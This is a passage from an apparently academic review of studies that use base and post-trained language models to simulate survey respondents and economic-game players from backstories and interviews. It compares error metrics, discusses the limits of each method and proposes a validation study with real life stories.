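Moon and colleagues tested Anthology with the base versions of Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. They compared it with two short prompts that gave the same traits, one as a brief biography and the other as questions and answers. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, using greedy matching for the stories. The last column shows the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

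| Model and survey topic | Short biography | Questions and answers | Life story | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, food and medicine | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Llama, politics | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| Llama, AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |
| Mixtral, food and medicine | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral, politics | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
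| Mixtral, AI and human enhancement | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories gave 3 to 10 per cent less error than the better short prompt. With Mixtral, they helped on one survey, but a short biography did better on the other two. The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 18 per cent in matching the human answers and 27 per cent in consistency, but these figures compare well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones. For Llama on the food survey, random stories had an error of 0.270, worse than either short prompt, so a life story that doesn't fit the respondent can be worse than no story.

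The consistency measure compares the correlations between answers to different questions. The researchers put the correlation of every pair of questions into a table, once for humans (H) and once for the model (V), and compute

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(V_{ij}-H_{ij})^2}.$$

For Llama on the food survey, d was 1.070 with life stories, 1.107 with short biographies and 0.418 between the human halves. The survey had eight questions, so its correlation matrix has 56 off-diagonal entries, and a typical correlation differed by about 0.14 with stories, 0.15 with biographies and 0.06 between the human halves. Stories had a lower d than both short prompts in five of the six comparisons, but the improvement was usually small, and in one case only 0.002.

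The researchers also tested Llama on subgroups of the food survey's respondents, divided by race, age, education and gender. Life stories had the lowest Wasserstein distance in all nine subgroups, by 0.010 to 0.030, but the best correlations in only four. Their distance was 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for people aged 65 or over, so stories did not remove the model's bias towards the young. Moon and colleagues suggest that their collection has too few stories from minority groups to provide close matches, even when each group has its proper share.

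Post-trained versions of the same models did far worse on the food survey. Their best results were 0.413 for Llama and 0.464 for Mixtral, though they had to answer as individuals, the method that suits assistants least. Llama-3-8B, a small base model, did about as badly, at 0.383 to 0.454, so using a base model did not by itself ensure good results.

An assistant can also help by writing the stories. In a second version of Anthology, the instruction-tuned Mixtral wrote a story to fit each respondent's traits, because base models often ignored the traits they were given. When the base Mixtral answered from these stories, its Wasserstein distances on the food (0.236) and AI (0.215) surveys were the lowest of any method tested with that model. But its correlations on the AI survey were the furthest from the human ones (d = 1.422).

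### Interview-length stories and views of the other party

A model can get a group's opinions roughly right by repeating what outsiders think the group believes. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tried to rule this out by using questions on which partisans are known to misjudge each other. A faithful simulation has to misjudge the other side in the same way the respondent's own side does.

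They replaced the single opening question with an interview of up to ten questions, taken from an American oral history project. Three base models (Mistral-Small, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B) wrote the answers, each with the interview so far in the prompt. A post-trained model then rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as web code. This produced about 40,000 stories, and the ten-question ones averaged about 2,100 words.

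Five base models answered the survey questions after reading the stories. In the first test, partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own supporters and from its opponents. The table averages the results for the two parties and shows Mixtral-8x22B, the base model whose gap came closest to the human one. The last row shows the results of a method in which GPT-4o reads expert-style notes on a backstory and reasons about how the person would answer.

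| | Hostility gap | Cohen's d | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.62 | 2.24 | – |
| Mixtral, questions and answers | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.138 |
| Mixtral, Anthology story | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.141 |
| Mixtral, interview story | 1.29 | 1.43 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4o agent | 1.38 | 3.70 | 0.151 |

The interview doubled Mixtral's gap, while the shorter Anthology story barely changed it. All five base models still understated the hostility, with gaps 43 to 82 per cent as large as the human one. GPT-4o came slightly closer to the human gap but made answers within each party far too uniform. The spread of answers within a party, calculated by dividing the gap by Cohen's d, was about half the human figure for GPT-4o and a quarter too large for Mixtral.

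In the second test, respondents judged whether each party's supporters would undermine democracy to help their own side. People tend to overestimate their opponents' willingness to do this. Qwen2-72B with interview stories reproduced most of the human gap (0.38 for Democrats and 0.37 for Republicans, against 0.45 and 0.40 in humans), but Llama-3.1-70B reproduced less than half of it (0.19 and 0.16).

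The third test concerned how people think the other side rates them. People usually expect more extreme ratings than the other side gives. Llama-3.1-70B got the direction of this error wrong with short personas but right with interview stories. With the same stories, Qwen2-72B exaggerated the error for Republicans to more than twice the human size (2.72 against 1.18). A researcher could therefore get a very different answer with another base model.

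The researchers also used Mistral-Small on the third test to check which features of the stories mattered. More stories and longer stories both reduced the error. Screening out inconsistent stories reduced it by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. A good part of the method's success thus depends on using an assistant to filter the base model's stories.

Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, put 34,907 of the interview stories into a public survey platform and repeated the three Pew tests. On the food survey, the stories reduced the Wasserstein distance to 0.147, from 0.235 with the better short prompt, and they also did better on the other two surveys. These gains are much larger than in the original study. The model was a LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the paper does not specify whether it was base or instruction-tuned. The short question-and-answer prompt also did far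 better than it had with the very similar Llama-3-8B, at 0.235 instead of 0.432. That difference is larger than any gain from stories in either study, so details of the set-up must matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues recommend the platform for trying out questionnaires and say it does not replace human participants.

### Partisans who share money

In January 2026, some of the same researchers moved from simulating opinions to simulating behaviour. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated four experiments in which Americans could give away part of $10 or ten raffle tickets, knowing only the other player's party. In the dictator game, the recipient keeps the gift. In the trust game, the recipient receives three times the gift and may return some of it.

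The partisan gap is how much more people give to a member of their own party than to a member of the other. The table shows this gap for Democratic givers, then Republican givers, with the base version of Mixtral-8x22B as the simulator.

| Experiment | Humans | Interview story | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.66, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.22 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.46, 2.33 | 2.62, 2.37 | 2.15, 1.87 |
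| Trust game, 2015 | 0.65, 1.22 | 0.65, 1.04 | 1.07, 0.99 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 2.11, 1.76 | 2.15, 1.31 | 1.92, 0.54 |

Across these eight gaps, Mixtral with interview stories missed by an average of 0.12. The other two simulators, the base versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small, missed by about 0.2. The three kinds of short prompt missed by 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the model. This is the strongest result for backstories so far.

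All of these simulations also used two additions to the prompt procedure, dating and consistency filtering. In dating, an interviewer asks what year it is and the simulated person gives the year of the experiment. The paper describes consistency filtering partly as removing implausible output with an instruction-tuned model and partly as reminding the simulated person of their identity and party. The table shows the effect of each addition for Mistral-Small with interview stories, averaged over Democrats and Republicans.

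| Experiment | Neither | Filtering only | Year only | Both | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 1.14 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

With the story alone, the gap was never more than 58 per cent of the human one. This fits the hostility results and the general tendency of base models to shrink differences between groups. Adding only the year had little effect or reduced the gap in three of the four experiments, but combining the year with filtering brought the gap close to the human one every time. The researchers don't explain why the two work so much better together. If part of the filtering consists of reminders about party, it may widen the gap by drawing attention to party, which would make the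 close match less informative about the stories.

The human results were also public before the models were trained, and the study has no further experiment to test the finished procedure on. A model can also match the gap without giving realistic amounts. In the 2014 dictator game, Mistral's simulated players gave 56 to 82 cents too much in every combination of parties, but these errors largely cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one gift from another.

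The simulation was also used to separate causes that the human experiments had mixed together. The partisan gap in the dictator game was much larger in 2019 than in 2014, and the 2019 experimenters suggested that Americans had become more partisan. But the instructions and the source of participants had changed too, so Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, wording and participant pool. In the simulated dictator game, the 2019 wording widened the gap by 1.18, the later year widened it by 0.40, and the change of participants had almost no effect (−0.02). A wording effect is plausible because the 2019 instructions ended by naming the recipient's party in capital letters. It remains a prediction, since no human data exist for the mixed combinations, but it would be cheap to test by giving both sets of instructions to people today.

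The next table lists which models had been through post-training, since nearly all of these simulations combine both kinds.

| Study | Stories written by | Answers given by | Work done by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | davinci-002 (base) | Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B (base) | Reading some traits from the stories |
| Partisan misperception | Three base models | Five base models | Rejecting faulty stories |
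| Partisan games | Base model | Mistral-Small, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B (base) | Rejecting faulty text |
| Anamnesis | Base models | LLaMA-3.1-8B, version not specified | Reading answers that don't fit the expected format |

In the dissertation that brings the first three studies together, Kang presents stories written by base models as a general way to tie a model to one coherent person. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because none of these studies tested whether a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the real person it was matched to. Overlapping teams also carried out the studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

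### Facts about a person and that person's choices

Binz and colleagues tested whether adding facts about a person improved the model's predictions of that person's responses in the psychology experiments in Psych-201. Before each participant's transcript, they placed a short interview with details such as age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available.

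The facts made almost no difference. Their effect (Cohen's d) ranged from −0.02 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to 0.02 for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. Results were generally similar for base and instruction-tuned models. The facts also helped little in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This need not contradict the partisan games, where knowing somebody's party was essential. A trait can produce a clear difference between groups and still help little in predicting an individual's choices, particularly when the model has already seen that person's earlier choices, as it has in Psych-201.

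Suppose cautious people choose a safe option 80 per cent of the time and bold people choose it 20 per cent of the time. Half of all people are cautious and half are bold, but among older people 60 per cent are cautious. Before the first choice, learning that a participant is older raises the predicted chance of a safe choice from 50 to 56 per cent (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20). Suppose the participant then makes five choices, four of them safe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next choice is safe is 79.1 per cent without the person's age and 79.4 per cent with it, so knowing their age now changes the prediction by only 0.3 points, compared with 6 points before the first choice.

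So the two sets of findings are compatible. The game studies looked at averages for a single decision with no history, while Psych-201 has long histories and its evaluation covers every response. Many Psych-201 tasks, such as word judgements, probably also depend less on demographic facts than sharing money with a political opponent does. Scoring only each participant's first response would show whether demographic facts help when there is no history.

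The result from Binz and colleagues counts against using persona prompts to predict individual behaviour in long experiments, but they added only short facts, so a real person's life story might still help. Anthology is also limited for this purpose because its stories are about invented people who share a few traits with the respondent. If Joan's matched story describes a strict father and a lost job, those details contain no information about the real Joan. Invented details can add realistic variety across a whole sample, but they are as likely to mislead as to help when predicting one person's behaviour.

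### Predicting answers from a person's other answers

A person's real answers to other questions are a better source of information about that person. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. Three post-trained models received five demographic facts about a respondent, the respondent's answers to 28 questions, and the national percentages for 14 further questions. They then predicted the respondent's own answers to those 14.

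| Method | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6 |
| Statistical model with demographic facts only | 47.0 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 |
| Random forest with the same facts and answers | 58.3 |

The demographic facts alone barely helped prediction, much as in Psych-201. The random forest, a standard statistical method, was trained on data from about 960 other respondents, which the language models did not have. Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90 per cent of the random forest's accuracy. However, it improved on always guessing the most common answer by only 5.5 points, compared with 11.7 for the random forest.

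Accuracy also depended on the topic. The language models correctly predicted which party a respondent thought would best improve welfare 67 per cent of the time, but they correctly placed respondents on an eleven-point scale from independence to unification with China only 23 per cent of the time. The random forest was right 56 per cent of the time on that question, so the respondents' other answers contained information that could predict it. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the language models hedge.

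Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, varied how much information eleven post-trained models received about each person. Three of their four tasks used surveys with 76 to 200 facts per respondent. More facts made individual predictions more accurate, with diminishing returns. The most informative fifth of the facts held about half of the predictive information, so a few well-chosen questions could be more useful than a long profile. As in other studies, more accurate individual predictions sometimes came with less accurate estimates of population percentages.

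Neither study included base models. Sorensen and colleagues also gave models some of each person's other answers in their World Values Survey test, and base models were only slightly more accurate than their instruction-tuned versions.

The best reported predictions of individuals' answers come from long interviews with those people. According to Ku and colleagues, Park and colleagues interviewed participants for two hours each, and the resulting simulations predicted their General Social Survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants later reproduced them. Since the participants repeated about 80 per cent of their answers, roughly 68 per cent of the predictions were correct. However, an interview of that length may contain many of the opinions the survey asks about, and the result does not show whether a base model would have used the interviews better than an assistant.

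### A test with real life stories

To settle the question, researchers would need life stories from the same people whose answers the models predict. Several hundred people could each give a long interview, then complete an unpublished survey and play a few one-decision games. Repeating the survey and games two weeks later would show how consistent people's own answers are.

Both models in several matched pairs would then predict each participant's answers from different prompts. A prompt could contain only the person's demographic traits, the person's own interview, an interview with someone else who has the same traits, an invented Anthology story, or the person's answers to other questions. A statistical model trained on part of the sample should serve as a baseline.

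The most important comparison is between a person's own interview and that of someone with the same demographic traits. If the model predicts Joan's answers better from her interview than from that of another 55-year-old woman with the same education, income and party, it is using information specific to Joan. If both interviews work equally well and both predict better than the list of traits, life stories improve simulated groups by adding realistic detail, and the story need not be the person's own. Researchers should repeat the comparison after removing passages in which participants directly state an opinion that the survey asks about, because a model could otherwise copy the answer from the interview.

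The scoring should cover individual answers, group percentages, the correlations between questions and the gaps between groups. Base and post-trained models should get the same prompts, word for word, with a temperature correction for each model. The interviews would be the main expense, and publishing them would raise privacy problems. Researchers who already have such interviews could avoid both the expense and the privacy problems by running open base models on their own computers.
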